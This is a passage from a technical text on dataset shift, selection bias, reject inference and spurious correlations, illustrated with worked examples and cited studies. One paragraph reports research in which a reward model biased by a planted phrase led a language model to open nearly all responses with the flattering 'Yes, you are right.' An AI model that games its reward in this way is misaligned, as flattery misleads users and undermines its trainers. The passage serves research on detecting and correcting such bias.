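| Positive among healthy people | 20% | 71% | 20% | 2% |
| Odds ratio | 36 | 36 | 36 | 3,600 |

Selection on X alone leaves P(Y|X) stable and resembles covariate shift, while selection on Y alone leaves P(X|Y) stable and resembles label shift. Selection on both variables generally leaves neither stable, and here it makes the test look far better than it is. Cleaning a dataset can have this effect. Storkey's example is discarding illegible handwritten characters when some characters are more likely than others to be written unclearly.

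The odds ratio in the last row is the odds of disease after a positive result divided by the odds after a negative one. Selection on either variable alone does not change it. Selection on both also leaves it unchanged if the inclusion probability is a function of x times a function of y. This form of selection produces a factorizable joint shift.

Even when P(Y|X) changes, the likelier label may stay the same. To get the population odds of disease for a given x, we divide the dataset odds by this ratio:

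r(x) = P(S=1 | x, Y=1) / P(S=1 | x, Y=0)

In the last dataset, the odds of illness after a positive result are 5. Among people with a positive result, the ill were r = 10 times as likely to be included as the healthy, so the population odds are 0.5 and the more likely label changes from ill to healthy. If r had been 4, the population odds would have been 1.25 and the label would have stayed the same. Matthias Hein proves a general condition of this kind in another chapter of the same volume. The condition is useful because a rough upper limit on r is often easier to defend than an exact value.

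### How selection creates dependence

Suppose Y and an attribute A are independent fair coin flips. A case enters the dataset with probability 0.9 if the flips match and 0.1 if they differ.

| A | Y | Share of population | Probability of inclusion | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 0.9 | 45% |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 0.1 | 5% |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.1 | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 0.9 | 45% |

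P(Y=1 | A=1) is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 in the dataset but 0.5 in the population. The graph is A → S ← Y, so S is a collider, and anyone who uses the dataset implicitly conditions on S = 1. A classifier that predicts Y from A is right for 90% of the dataset, including any part held out for testing, but for half of the population and 10% of the excluded cases. As with the hidden common cause earlier, the separate distributions of A and Y don't reveal the problem.

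Federici, Tomioka and Forré, in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, prove that if P(Y|X) differs between included and excluded cases, a model that fits the included cases perfectly must give wrong probabilities for some of the excluded ones. In their example, a model is trained to predict cholesterol from blood pressure, using data from people who complained of chest pain. It overestimates cholesterol at every blood pressure level.

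*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) points out that randomization doesn't prevent selection bias. Let A be random assignment to a useless drug and Y be recovery, and suppose the table's dataset includes only patients who returned the final questionnaire. The drug then appears to raise the recovery rate from 10% to 90%. Assigning the drug at random rules out confounding by a common cause, but patients still decide whether to reply. The epidemiologist Hernán notes that economists often call confounding "selection bias", which can hide the difference between the two.

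Selection can also change P(Y|X) if it depends on neither X nor Y directly. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, consider predicting a tumour's volume (Y) from a scan (X) that also depends on the dose of a contrast agent (M). In their toy example, X is simply Y plus M plus noise. If researchers discard poor scans based on the scan alone, P(Y|X) stays the same. But if patients who received a low dose are less likely to enter the dataset, this path is open once we condition on X:

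Y → X ← M → S

Doses in the dataset are higher than usual, so the same scan value corresponds to a smaller tumour. A model trained on this dataset will underestimate tumour volume in the population, even though volume is independent of dose.

### Selection compared with a changed cause

The smoking ban reduced the share of smokers from 50% to 20%. A study of the pre-ban population that recruits every non-smoker but only one smoker in four also has 20% smokers, and its joint distribution of smoking, cancer and weight loss is the same as the population's after the ban. The data alone can't distinguish a fall in smoking from under-recruitment of smokers. The ban lowers the population's cancer rate from 5.5% to 2.8%, whereas 2.8% of the study's participants have cancer while the population's rate is still 5.5%.

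Selecting on an effect changes the distribution of its causes in the data, while intervening on the effect's mechanism does not. The diet that made everyone lose weight didn't change the cancer rate, but patients at a clinic for people who have lost weight have a higher cancer rate than the population and are more likely to smoke (65% instead of 50%). For the same reason, selecting on the disease test's result produced a covariate shift even though the disease causes the result. A graph with D would need arrows into both variables to represent that shift.

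Selection is also limited in how much it can change a distribution. Since no inclusion probability exceeds one,

P_source(x, y) / P_target(x, y) = P(S=1 | x, y) / P(S=1) ≤ 1 / P(S=1)

Hein derives two conditions from this. The support condition requires every case possible in the source to be possible in the target. The boundedness condition requires the ratio on the left to stay below some finite number c. If both hold, we can produce the source by selecting each case from the target with probability equal to its ratio divided by c. For the balanced dataset in the first table, ill people have the largest ratio, 5, so a dataset with that composition can include at most 20% of the population.

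Selection on X alone therefore produces a covariate shift whenever it changes P(X), but some covariate shifts cannot come from selection. In the earlier example with three age groups, the source hospital treated the oldest patients and the target hospital did not, so selecting from the target population could not have produced the source data.

The boundedness condition can fail even if the support condition holds. Suppose an input is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both domains, with mean 1 in the source and mean 0 in the target. The ratio of source to target density is e^(x − 1/2), which grows without limit as x increases. It is about 90 at x = 5 and about 13,000 at x = 10. Whatever share of the population we include, some values of x would need an inclusion probability above one. This matters less for real measurements, which usually have a limited range.

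### Weighting by the inverse of the inclusion probability

If we know each case's inclusion probability, we can undo the selection by giving every included case the weight 1/P(S=1 | x, y). In the coin example, cases whose coins agree get a weight of 1.11 and the others get a weight of 10. All four combinations then have equal total weight, and P(Y=1 | A=1) is again 0.5. The unequal weights make estimates less precise. By the earlier formula for unequal weights, 1,000 weighted cases carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones.

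Inclusion probabilities are easiest to estimate when selection depends only on X. Moreno-Torres and colleagues suggest training a classifier to predict inclusion from the inputs, which we often have for excluded cases too. The classifier's estimates must be well calibrated, because an error in a small probability causes a large error in the weight. Up to a constant factor, these weights are the importance weights for covariate shift. If selection also depends on Y, this approach fails because we don't know Y for the excluded cases. We then need to get the inclusion probabilities from the study design or make further assumptions.

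Like importance weighting, this method cannot restore a group that is missing from the data. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart failure dataset that contains only men, from which neither method could recover the women. Weighting requires that every case in the target could also occur in the source, but selection guarantees only that every source case could occur in the target.

### Heckman's two-step method

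James Heckman's method, in its two-step version from 1979, allows inclusion to depend on the outcome through unobserved factors. It suits an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a study of how a training programme affects earnings, in which people who earn more are more likely to report their earnings. The method assumes two linear equations:

earnings = b₁ · x₁ + u₁
a person reports if b₂ · x₂ + u₂ > 0

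The noise terms u₁ and u₂ have a joint normal distribution and may be correlated. The first step estimates b₂ by predicting who reports, using the characteristics x₂ of everyone in the study. This gives each person a score z = b₂ · x₂. The second step is a regression of reported earnings on x₁ and one additional variable:

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability of reporting. If u₂ has a standard deviation of 1, λ is the average u₂ among people with score z who report. It is about 0.2 for people with a 90% chance of reporting and 1.8 for people with a 10% chance. Someone who was unlikely to report but did probably has a high u₂. If the noise terms are correlated, that person's earnings tend to be unusually high or low for their characteristics. Including λ in the regression accounts for this difference, so the regression can estimate b₁ without bias.

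The correction assumes that the equations are linear and the distribution is normal. We can't fully check these assumptions because we never see the missing earnings. The correction also works poorly if x₁ and x₂ contain the same variables. Moreno-Torres and colleagues explain that λ may then be highly correlated with the uncorrected prediction, which leaves little information to separate the two. In practice, the method needs a variable that predicts well whether people report their earnings but doesn't affect those earnings, perhaps the number of times an interviewer called.

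### What the graph allows us to recover

Bareinboim and colleagues study what can be recovered from the graph alone, without assumptions about the form of the equations. They prove that P(y|x) is recoverable from the selected data if and only if X d-separates S from Y. When it does, P(y|x) equals the conditional distribution in the selected data.

When the graph allows inclusion to depend on Y even given X, two populations can fit the graph and produce identical datasets but have different values of P(y|x). Suppose 90% of cases in a dataset have Y = 1, whatever the value of X. The population figure could also be 90%, if inclusion is independent of Y, or it could be 50%, if cases with Y = 1 are nine times as likely to be included. More data from the same selection process would not help us decide between them.

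Some unselected data can make recovery possible. Suppose a set of variables C, together with X, d-separates S from Y. If we have measured C and X in the population, then

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c, S=1) · P(c | x)

The first factor comes from the dataset and the second from the population, where no one needs to measure Y. Return to chest pain and cholesterol, with invented numbers. Among people with high blood pressure, 60% of those with chest pain and 20% of those without it have high cholesterol. A clinic's records include everyone with chest pain and one in twelve of the others. If a quarter of people with high blood pressure have chest pain, they make up 80% of the clinic's records for that group, and 52% of the group's records show high cholesterol. A population survey of blood pressure and chest pain supplies the correct proportions:

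0.25 · 60% + 0.75 · 20% = 30%

If the clinic had recorded only people with chest pain, it would have no data for estimating the 20%. Like weighting, the formula therefore requires the inclusion probability to be above zero for every relevant combination of x and c.

*Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (Hafer and Marx, 2025) describes an existing method for continuous outcomes that replaces the sum with two regressions. The first predicts Y from X and C in the selected data. The second regresses those predictions, made for the unselected data, on X alone. The paper extends this method to estimate causal effects when there is also confounding.

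Bareinboim and colleagues also cover cases where the population distribution of Y is known instead. If selection depends only on Y, the dataset provides P(x|y), and Bayes' rule combines this with the known P(y) to give P(y|x), as in the correction for label shift.

### Loan applicants without outcomes

Lenders see whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan. A credit model is therefore trained on accepted applicants, but it has to score everyone who applies. "Reject inference" is the credit industry's term for attempts to use the rejected applications.

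The type of selection depends on how the lender decides. If it uses only the recorded characteristics X, P(Y|X) is the same among accepted applicants as among all applicants. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that staff sometimes overrule the model, for example by rejecting someone because of a court judgment that is not among its inputs. Selection then depends on information outside X that also predicts default, so P(Y|X) can differ between accepted applicants and all applicants.

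Kozodoi and colleagues studied this with data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% defaulted, meaning they fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the applicants accepted in the normal way. The recorded applications can't fully explain this gap, because even if all 18,047 rejected applicants in the data had defaulted, the overall rate would have been only 58%. But Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applications, a much smaller share than in the data, so the data may omit many rejections. At those acceptance rates, a default rate of 73% to 84% among rejected applicants would account for the gap.

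Kozodoi and colleagues' reject inference method adds some rejected applicants to the training data with predicted labels. It excludes the rejected applicants least like the accepted ones, because their predicted labels are unreliable, and those most like the accepted ones, because they add little information. They conclude that reject inference can improve credit models only modestly.

They found it more useful to correct the evaluation. Their method draws random labels for rejected applicants according to earlier risk scores, calculates the model's performance, and averages over many draws. Using it to choose the acceptance rate improved estimated profit by about 8%. The result depends on the quality of those scores, which may come from models trained on accepted applicants.

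A lender might instead look for a shadow variable, which predicts default but doesn't affect acceptance once we know the applicant's other characteristics and whether they would default. Under further conditions, such a variable makes the distribution of the missing outcomes identifiable even if selection depends on Y. (Heckman's method needs the opposite, a variable that predicts acceptance but not default.) *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) argues that a characteristic cannot qualify if a lender trying to minimize defaults uses it, because it then influences acceptance. Bücker found no usable shadow variable in either of two credit datasets. A suitable variable would probably have to be something the lender didn't know or couldn't use.

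Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that if a lender follows a fixed rule, some applicants have no chance of acceptance. Any prediction of whether those applicants would repay is then an extrapolation.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives a range of possible risks, instead of a single estimate, for applicants who had some chance of acceptance. The user chooses a limit Γ on how much the odds of default can differ between accepted and rejected applicants with the same characteristics. Suppose a lender accepts a quarter of such applicants and half of those accepted default. With Γ = 2, between a third and two thirds of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, so the overall rate lies between 37.5% and 62.5%. Outcomes for rejected applicants would narrow that range, but more loans under the same policy would not. In experiments that hid known repayments, revealing about 16% of the hidden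 outcomes removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity about a model's largest errors when Mansouri's method chose which ones to reveal, compared with 16% when the choice was random. Those outcomes already existed, whereas a lender would usually have to grant loans to rejected applicants to learn theirs.

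## How confounding and selection create spurious correlations

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish cows (Y = 1) from camels (Y = 0) in photographs whose background is either grass (A = 1) or sand (A = 0). Two photographers each took half of the pictures. One photographed cows 90% of the time and worked on grass 90% of the time. The other photographed camels 90% of the time and worked on sand 90% of the time. Neither chose the background based on the animal.

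Let C be the photographer, with C = 1 for the first. C is a common cause of A and Y, and each of them equals C in 90% of pictures. A picture on grass shows a cow if A and Y both equal C or if neither does:

P(Y=1 | A=1) = 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82

In the target, the photographers have swapped places, so A equals C only 10% of the time:

P(Y=1 | A=1) = 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18

The photographers choose their animals as before, and only the mechanism of A has changed. But conditioning on A opens the path D → A ← C → Y, as with the hidden common cause in an earlier section.

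The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation. It doesn't come from the causal relations between the label and the features of interest, such as the animal's shape, and it can change between source and target. Selection can also create a spurious correlation, as it did between the two independent coins, whose flips entered the dataset more often when they matched.

### Why classifiers use the background

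A classifier trained to minimize its average error will use any feature that adds information about the label. Suppose the animal's shape identifies it correctly in 80% of pictures, whatever the background. When shape and background disagree in the source, the background is right slightly more often, so the best classifier always follows the background. Its accuracy is 82% in the source but 18% in the target, while a classifier that used shape alone would be right 80% of the time in both.

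With clearer pictures, where shape is right 90% of the time, the best classifier follows the shape, but the background still affects its confidence. It gives a cow-shaped animal on sand a 66% chance of being a cow, while the true probability in the target is 98%.

Neural networks also tend to prefer features that have a simple relation to the label. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) tested this in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, using artificial data with five classes. The range of one feature is divided into five equal parts, and the part a value falls in determines the class, apart from 10% label noise. A second feature has a linear relation to the class that almost always holds in the training data but never in the target data. Ordinary training reached 73% accuracy on the target data, although the first feature alone allows about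 90%.

### Four relations between an attribute and the label

Kaur and colleagues describe such problems with one general graph. X_c stands for the features that cause the label, which nobody records separately. The input X, such as a picture, depends on both X_c and the attribute A:

X_c → Y, X_c → X ← A

The attribute can then relate to the label in four ways, and each implies a different independence between X_c and A. ("Causal" here means that the label causes the attribute.)

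| Relation | Graph | Example of A | X_c is independent of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | no link between A and Y | hospital that stained a tissue slide | with or without conditioning on Y |
| Causal | Y → A | background that someone chose to suit the bird | given Y |
| Confounded | Y ← C → A | region of a satellite image labelled by land use | without conditioning on Y |
| Selected | Y → S ← A | background, if editors kept pictures where it suits the animal | given Y |

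The entries follow from d-separation. Under the causal relation, two paths connect X_c and A. The path X_c → X ← A is blocked because X is a collider. The path X_c → Y → A is a chain, so it is open unless we condition on Y.

Under the confounded relation, the second path is X_c → Y ← C → A. Y is a collider here, so the path is blocked without any conditioning. Conditioning on Y opens it, just as learning the witness's report made the two coin tosses dependent in the first section.

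No single independence holds in every row of the table for all three relations between A and Y. Kaur and colleagues prove that any method that always imposes the same independence will fail on some datasets, even with only one attribute. This helps explain why, in earlier comparisons, methods that worked well on one kind of shift failed on another.

### Turning the independence into a penalty

A model that relies only on X_c must satisfy the same independences as X_c. The algorithm of Kaur and colleagues therefore asks the user for the type of relation, looks up the independence, and penalizes the network for violating it. If the relation is causal or selected, the training loss is:

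prediction loss + λ · Σ MMD[ P(φ(X) | A=a, Y=y), P(φ(X) | A=a′, Y=y) ]

Here φ(X) is the network's representation of the input, and the sum covers every label and every pair of attribute values. MMD, described in the section on generalized target shift, measures the mismatch between two distributions. The penalty compares waterbirds over water with waterbirds over land, and does the same for landbirds. If the relation is confounded, the algorithm drops Y from the formula and compares all pictures over water with all pictures over land. If X_c may differ between training domains, the algorithm makes each comparison within a domain.

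Choosing the wrong penalty can discourage a network from using the right feature. In Waterbirds, a standard dataset of composite pictures, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. If there are equal numbers of both birds, a feature that identifies waterbirds perfectly is present in 95% of the water pictures and 5% of the land pictures. The unconditional penalty would push the network to discard this feature, but the conditional penalty for it is zero.

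The table shows accuracy in an unseen domain. For the birds, this is the accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Colour, lighting and bird background have a causal relation to the label, and the other attributes are independent of the label.

| Shifted attribute | Ordinary training | Best of 14 other methods | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour | 30.9% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
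| Digits: rotation | 61.9% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Digits: both | 25.2% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Toys: lighting | 65.5% | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| Toys: camera direction | 78.6% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Toys: both | 64.0% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| Birds: background | 66.0% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Birds: background and weather | 37.0% | 64.7% | 70.5% |

The gain comes almost entirely from attributes that correlate with the label. In the digit task, colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training cases but 10% of target cases, and label noise limited the best possible accuracy to 75%. Part of the advantage on digits and toys may come from extra information, since only the new method received the colour and lighting labels. The other methods had the same information only for bird backgrounds.

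Kaur and colleagues compared different constraints on the toy-lighting task to isolate the effect of the choice of constraint. The correct one, which conditions on both label and domain, gave 85.4% accuracy. Conditioning on the label alone gave 79.7%, on the domain alone 76.2%, and on neither 72.7%. All of these beat ordinary training, but with well-chosen penalty strengths. With a stronger penalty, accuracy under the domain-only constraint fell below 40%, while accuracy under the correct constraint hardly changed. They chose the settings using validation data that resembled the target, which someone preparing for an unknown target would not have.

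The image experiments covered only causal and independent attributes. The evidence for confounded and selected attributes comes from artificial data. In those experiments, the unconditional constraint did better under confounding and the conditional constraint did better under selection, as the theory predicts.

### Knowing the relation in advance

The method requires practitioners to know the type of relation, which they may be unsure of. Kaur and colleagues argue that this takes much less knowledge than specifying a full causal graph, and that people often know the type from how they collected the data. For example, someone who made a dataset by pasting birds onto backgrounds knows that the label determined the background. A statistical test can also show whether the attribute is independent of the label.

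The other three relations (causal, confounded and selected) are harder to tell apart. The data are enough to distinguish them if all attributes are observed and of the same type, and X_c has the same distribution in every domain. In that case, if the label is independent of the domain given the attribute, the relation is selected. If it isn't, but the input is independent of the domain given the attribute and the label, the relation is causal. Otherwise it is confounded. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that in general the user has to specify which relation holds.

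Their own examples show that this can be difficult. They classify position as confounded in some COVID-19 data where patients who were lying down were more likely to be ill. But if patients lay down because the disease had made them too weak to stand, the relation is causal and the constraint has to condition on the label. They also call the region of a satellite image confounded because regions where images are easier to collect are over-represented, but this could equally be selection.

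Data from several environments may help distinguish confounding from selection. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* shows that a change in a hidden common cause alters the observed mechanisms of only its effects, whereas a change in a selection rule also alters the mechanisms of variables further upstream. We can use this difference only if we have measured the upstream variables, such as the causes of Y, and image datasets rarely record them.

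### Counterfactual invariance

Practitioners often test a model by changing something irrelevant in an input and checking whether the prediction changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this test into a definition. Let X(a) be the input we would have seen if the attribute had been a and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to A if

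f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′

A classifier that meets this condition gives the same answer for a cow on grass and the same cow on sand. We usually have only one of the two pictures, so we can't check the condition directly. But an invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that A doesn't influence, and it must therefore share that part's independences. These are testable in ordinary data if someone has recorded A:

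| Prediction | A and Y linked by confounding | A and Y linked by selection |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (X → Y) | f(X) independent of A | f(X) independent of A given Y |
| Anticausal (Y → X) | f(X) independent of A given Y | f(X) independent of A given Y |

The cow photographs are an anticausal case, because the animal (Y) determines the shape. The path from shape to background (A) is shape ← Y ← C → A, and conditioning on Y blocks it. A perfect classifier that ignores the background still predicts "cow" for 82% of grass pictures and 18% of sand pictures, because those are the percentages that contain cows. Requiring its predictions to be independent of the background would make it less accurate.

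In one causal case, a model predicts from a product review's text whether readers will vote it helpful, and the attribute is the review's sentiment. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and readers may also give books more helpful votes, which would make product type a common cause of sentiment and votes. The part of the text that sentiment doesn't influence is connected to sentiment only through the votes, which are a collider. Predictions based on that part should therefore be independent of sentiment when we don't condition on the votes.

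If a site instead published only reviews that were either positive or popular, selection would create the link, and the independence would hold only given the votes. The table's entry for this case also requires the association to be purely spurious, meaning that once we know the sentiment and the part of the text that sentiment doesn't influence, the rest of the text gives no further information about the label.

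If A is a protected attribute such as sex, these conditions correspond to criteria from fairness research. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be independent of A, while equalized odds requires this independence given Y. The causal structure determines which of them an invariant predictor has to satisfy.

Passing the independence test doesn't prove that a predictor is invariant. A model could reverse its prediction whenever a review's sentiment changed and still predict "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. The tests can also be too strict. They rely on the assumption that the part of the text that sentiment doesn't influence is statistically independent of sentiment. In the example, product type probably shows in that part too, since a review of a book mentions reading. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the penalty discards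 more information than necessary.

If the causal relations and P(Y) stay the same, and only the distribution of the common cause or the selection rule changes, the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss is also the best invariant predictor in the target domain. When X causes Y, this guarantee requires further conditions. A predictor that isn't invariant may still do better in every domain. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which would be more helpful on any site.

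Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, a language model from 2018. In one experiment, they added meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" in Amazon reviews, so that the suffix correlated with the star rating. Predicting the rating is anticausal, since the reviewer writes the text to explain the rating. With the conditional penalty, which matches this anticausal structure, swapping the suffixes changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels. With the unconditional penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and reaching it reduced accuracy.

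Another test swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swaps, but in the anticausal task the unconditional penalty made them more sensitive than using no penalty. When the association between sentiment and helpfulness was reversed in the test data, an unpenalized model did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty did much better and lost only a little accuracy on data like the training set.

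### Tests on current vision and language models

Large models learn from far more varied data than the small, single-task networks in these experiments, but they can still rely on misleading context. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee et al., 2025) collected 124 spurious correlations from errors GPT-4o made on ordinary questions about images, such as judging from an umbrella that the weather is rainy when the sun is visible. For each correlation, the researchers generated images with and without the misleading feature. Fifteen models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered 23% to 51% of questions correctly when the feature was present, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. Random guessing would give 41%.

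This benchmark is itself a selected dataset, because Yang and colleagues kept a correlation only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points. The results therefore show that such failures exist but don't measure how common they are. The 124 cases came from 11,225 errors, but GPT-4o did the initial screening and may have missed many others.

Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy on the original images from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated examples raised its accuracy on correlations it had not seen from 35% to 78%, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%. Some of the context that misleads a model in these images evidently helps it answer ordinary questions.

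Larger models alone don't solve the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares 194 public models on tasks such as recognizing hair colour when it correlates with gender. More training data helped somewhat, and curated datasets beat unfiltered ones of the same size by up to 25% in accuracy on the worst group. Measuring the problem takes care because, as *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out, a model that ignores the background may still do worse on pictures with unusual backgrounds if the animals in them are easy to confuse. To separate this effect from reliance on the background, the paper tests 18 models on pictures with controlled changes.

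Someone must name the attribute before any of the penalties above can be applied. *SPELUNKA* (2026) automates that step for vision-language models by captioning images and using a language model to propose unanticipated associations.

A common source of spurious correlations in language models is the reward model, which scores responses during training. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied Veitch and colleagues' penalties to reward models built on Llama 3 8B. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." before the preferred response 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. After ordinary training, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 93% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 63%, and the conditional one to 20%.

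Wang and colleagues derived only the unconditional penalty from their causal graph and tried the conditional penalty as a variant. The four relations may explain why the conditional penalty worked better. The experimenters added the phrase according to the label, so the relation was causal and the constraint should condition on the label. Results on other biases were more mixed. On film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the bias but lowered average accuracy on reviews mentioning the biased concept from 74% to 58%.

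Another approach is to construct the counterfactual pairs, which language models have made much easier. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) labels pairs of answers to an unrelated question as ties, so that a reward model doesn't learn to prefer bullet points for their own sake. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They trained Qwen3-4B on conversations that mention no people, then used reinforcement learning to make it more helpful. Its responses improved, but they also differed more between the two versions of a prompt. The reward model contributed, since it scored identical responses higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

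The most successful remedy for open-ended answers swaps the demographic words in one response and scores both responses under the same prompt, so that the prompt's effect on the reward model's score cancels out. This remedy and three others slowed the growth of the differences, but none prevented it. Because a patient's sex is irrelevant to some medical questions and essential to others, Demir and colleagues applied the remedies only to pairs labelled, under rules developed with domain experts, as needing the same answer.

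## Why the names of shifts conflict, and how causal direction explains it

Researchers use most names for shifts in more than one way, and some of the meanings are opposites. For their 2012 survey, Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift. In one of them the input distribution varies "but the functional relation p(y|x) remains unchanged". In another, by Cieslak and Chawla, covariate shift has occurred when

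P(y | x, t₁) ≠ P(y | x, t₂)

where t is a hidden variable that differs between the datasets. The first definition requires P(Y|X) to stay the same, and the second requires it to change. (Chawla is also one of the survey's authors.) A paper by Bickel and colleagues contains two definitions that aren't equivalent. One lets the training and test distributions "differ arbitrarily", while the other adds that there is only one P(y|x). A reader who takes importance weighting from a paper that uses the first meaning and applies it to a shift that fits only the second has no reason to expect it to work.

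Label shift, by contrast, has too many names. González and colleagues call it prior probability shift and list seven alternatives, including target shift, global drift and class-prior change. Covariate shift has two names that contradict each other. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that some authors call it "real concept drift", while *Affinity Clustering Framework for Data Debiasing Using Pairwise Distribution Discrepancy* (Ghodsi and Ntoutsi, 2023) gives its other name as "virtual shift".

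### Sorting problems by causal direction first

Moreno-Torres and colleagues propose to settle the causal direction before naming the shift, using a distinction from Fawcett and Flach (2005). Credit card fraud is their example of an X → Y problem, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Medical diagnosis is usually a Y → X problem. Each name then refers to one factor of the joint distribution in causal order:

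| Name | In X → Y problems | In Y → X problems |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) changes, P(Y given X) doesn't | cannot occur |
| Prior probability shift | cannot occur | P(Y) changes, P(X given Y) doesn't |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) changes, P(X) doesn't | P(X given Y) changes, P(Y) doesn't |

Causal direction explains much of the conflict. A change in P(Y|X) is a change in mechanism if X causes Y, but it can be a side effect of new class frequencies if Y causes X. A definition that mentions only P(Y|X) covers both cases.

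The remedy works only if the arrows represent causation. Ghodsi and Ntoutsi adopt the same restrictions but read the arrow as a conditional probability, "pronounced as Y given X". Any joint distribution can be factored in either order, so under that reading every dataset is both an X → Y and a Y → X problem, and the restrictions exclude nothing.

### Where the survey contradicts its own definitions

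In their closing summary, Moreno-Torres and colleagues define prior probability shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed, but their formal definition fixes P(X|Y) instead. Since P(y) = Σ P(y|x) · P(x), P(Y) can change while P(Y|X) stays fixed only if P(X) changes, so every prior probability shift in the summary's sense is also a covariate shift. The disease test from the earlier sections would no longer count as prior probability shift, because P(Y|X) changed when the share of ill people among positive results fell from 82% to 33%.

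This is probably a slip, but an easy one to make. González and colleagues give an example in which a model learns from handwritten digits from 0 to 9 and then reads binary numbers, which contain only 0 and 1. They first write that P(Y|X) is unchanged, because the relation between shapes and digits is the same. They then explain that new class frequencies do change P(Y|X), and include this in their definition. Suppose a scrawl is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7 in the decimal data. In the binary data it must be a 1, so the probability that it is a 1 has doubled, even though the meaning of "1" hasn't changed.

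The survey first defines "dataset shift" as any difference between the joint distributions, which includes covariate shift, but its summary reserves the term for changes that fit none of the other types.

The other inconsistency is the covariate shift example with a moving boundary, mentioned in the section on covariate shift. In the source, the two classes have bell-shaped distributions around −1.5 and 1.5. In the target, the second class is centred on 0.5. If the classes are equally common, the best boundary lies halfway between the centres, so it moves from 0 to −0.5. It could not move if P(Y|X) were fixed. With a variance of 0.5, an input of 0 has a 50% chance of belonging to the second class in the source and an 88% chance in the target. P(X|Y) has changed, so by the survey's own definitions this is a concept shift in a Y → X problem.

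A genuine covariate shift could move the inputs in the same way, but the labels would still follow the old rule, with the boundary at 0. About 24% of the cluster around 0.5 lies below that boundary, and most of those cases would belong to the first class. An earlier example in the survey correctly fixes a curve for P(Y|X) and moves only the inputs.

The restriction on direction is also too strict. In the section on selection bias, selecting people by their test result produced a covariate shift even though the disease causes the result. The survey's definitions don't count this as covariate shift. Because P(Y) and P(X|Y) both change, the case falls into a residual category that Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider rare and, for now, "impossible to solve". Yet a model that has learned the risk for each test result needs no correction. The survey's discussion of selection bias also allows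 selection on X to produce covariate shift, without any condition on the causal direction.

### Concept shift with and without a changed mechanism

For many authors, concept shift is any change in P(Y|X). Federici and colleagues turn this into a measure:

I(X, Y; T) = I(X; T) + I(Y; T | X)

T indicates whether a case belongs to the training or the test data, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity carries about another. They call the first term on the right covariate shift and the second concept shift. In the disease test example, the disease rate falls from 50% to 10%. If each dataset supplies half of the cases, the total is 0.15 bits, of which 0.06 count as covariate shift and 0.09 as concept shift, even though only one mechanism has changed. The total also equals I(Y; T) + I(X; T | Y). This split follows the causal order and assigns all 0.15 bits to the disease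 rate and none to the test, which matches what changed.

A change in P(Y|X) can also come from a variable missing from the data. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) illustrates concept shift with toxic language detection. Some minorities have reclaimed words that others use as slurs, so whether a sentence is toxic depends on the speaker. If the data omit the speaker, a new mix of speakers can change P(toxic | text) even if every group uses the words as before. In Michel's other example, translators follow different conventions, so the mechanism itself changes.

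The name "concept shift" can even describe a shift in which P(Y|X) stays the same. In *GOOD*, a benchmark for models of graph-structured data such as molecules, Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) define concept shift as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed. They find that P(X) "inevitably" changes when they construct the shift, but keep the name "for simplicity". In one of their datasets, each colour goes with a particular handwritten digit, and the pairing differs between training and test data. They also assume that some of the input features fully determine the label, and for digits this would be the shape. A red 7 is then a 7 in both domains, so P(Y | shape, colour) cannot change. Only P(Y | colour) and the distribution of the inputs change. By their own definition this is covariate shift, and in causal terms it is a changed spurious correlation.

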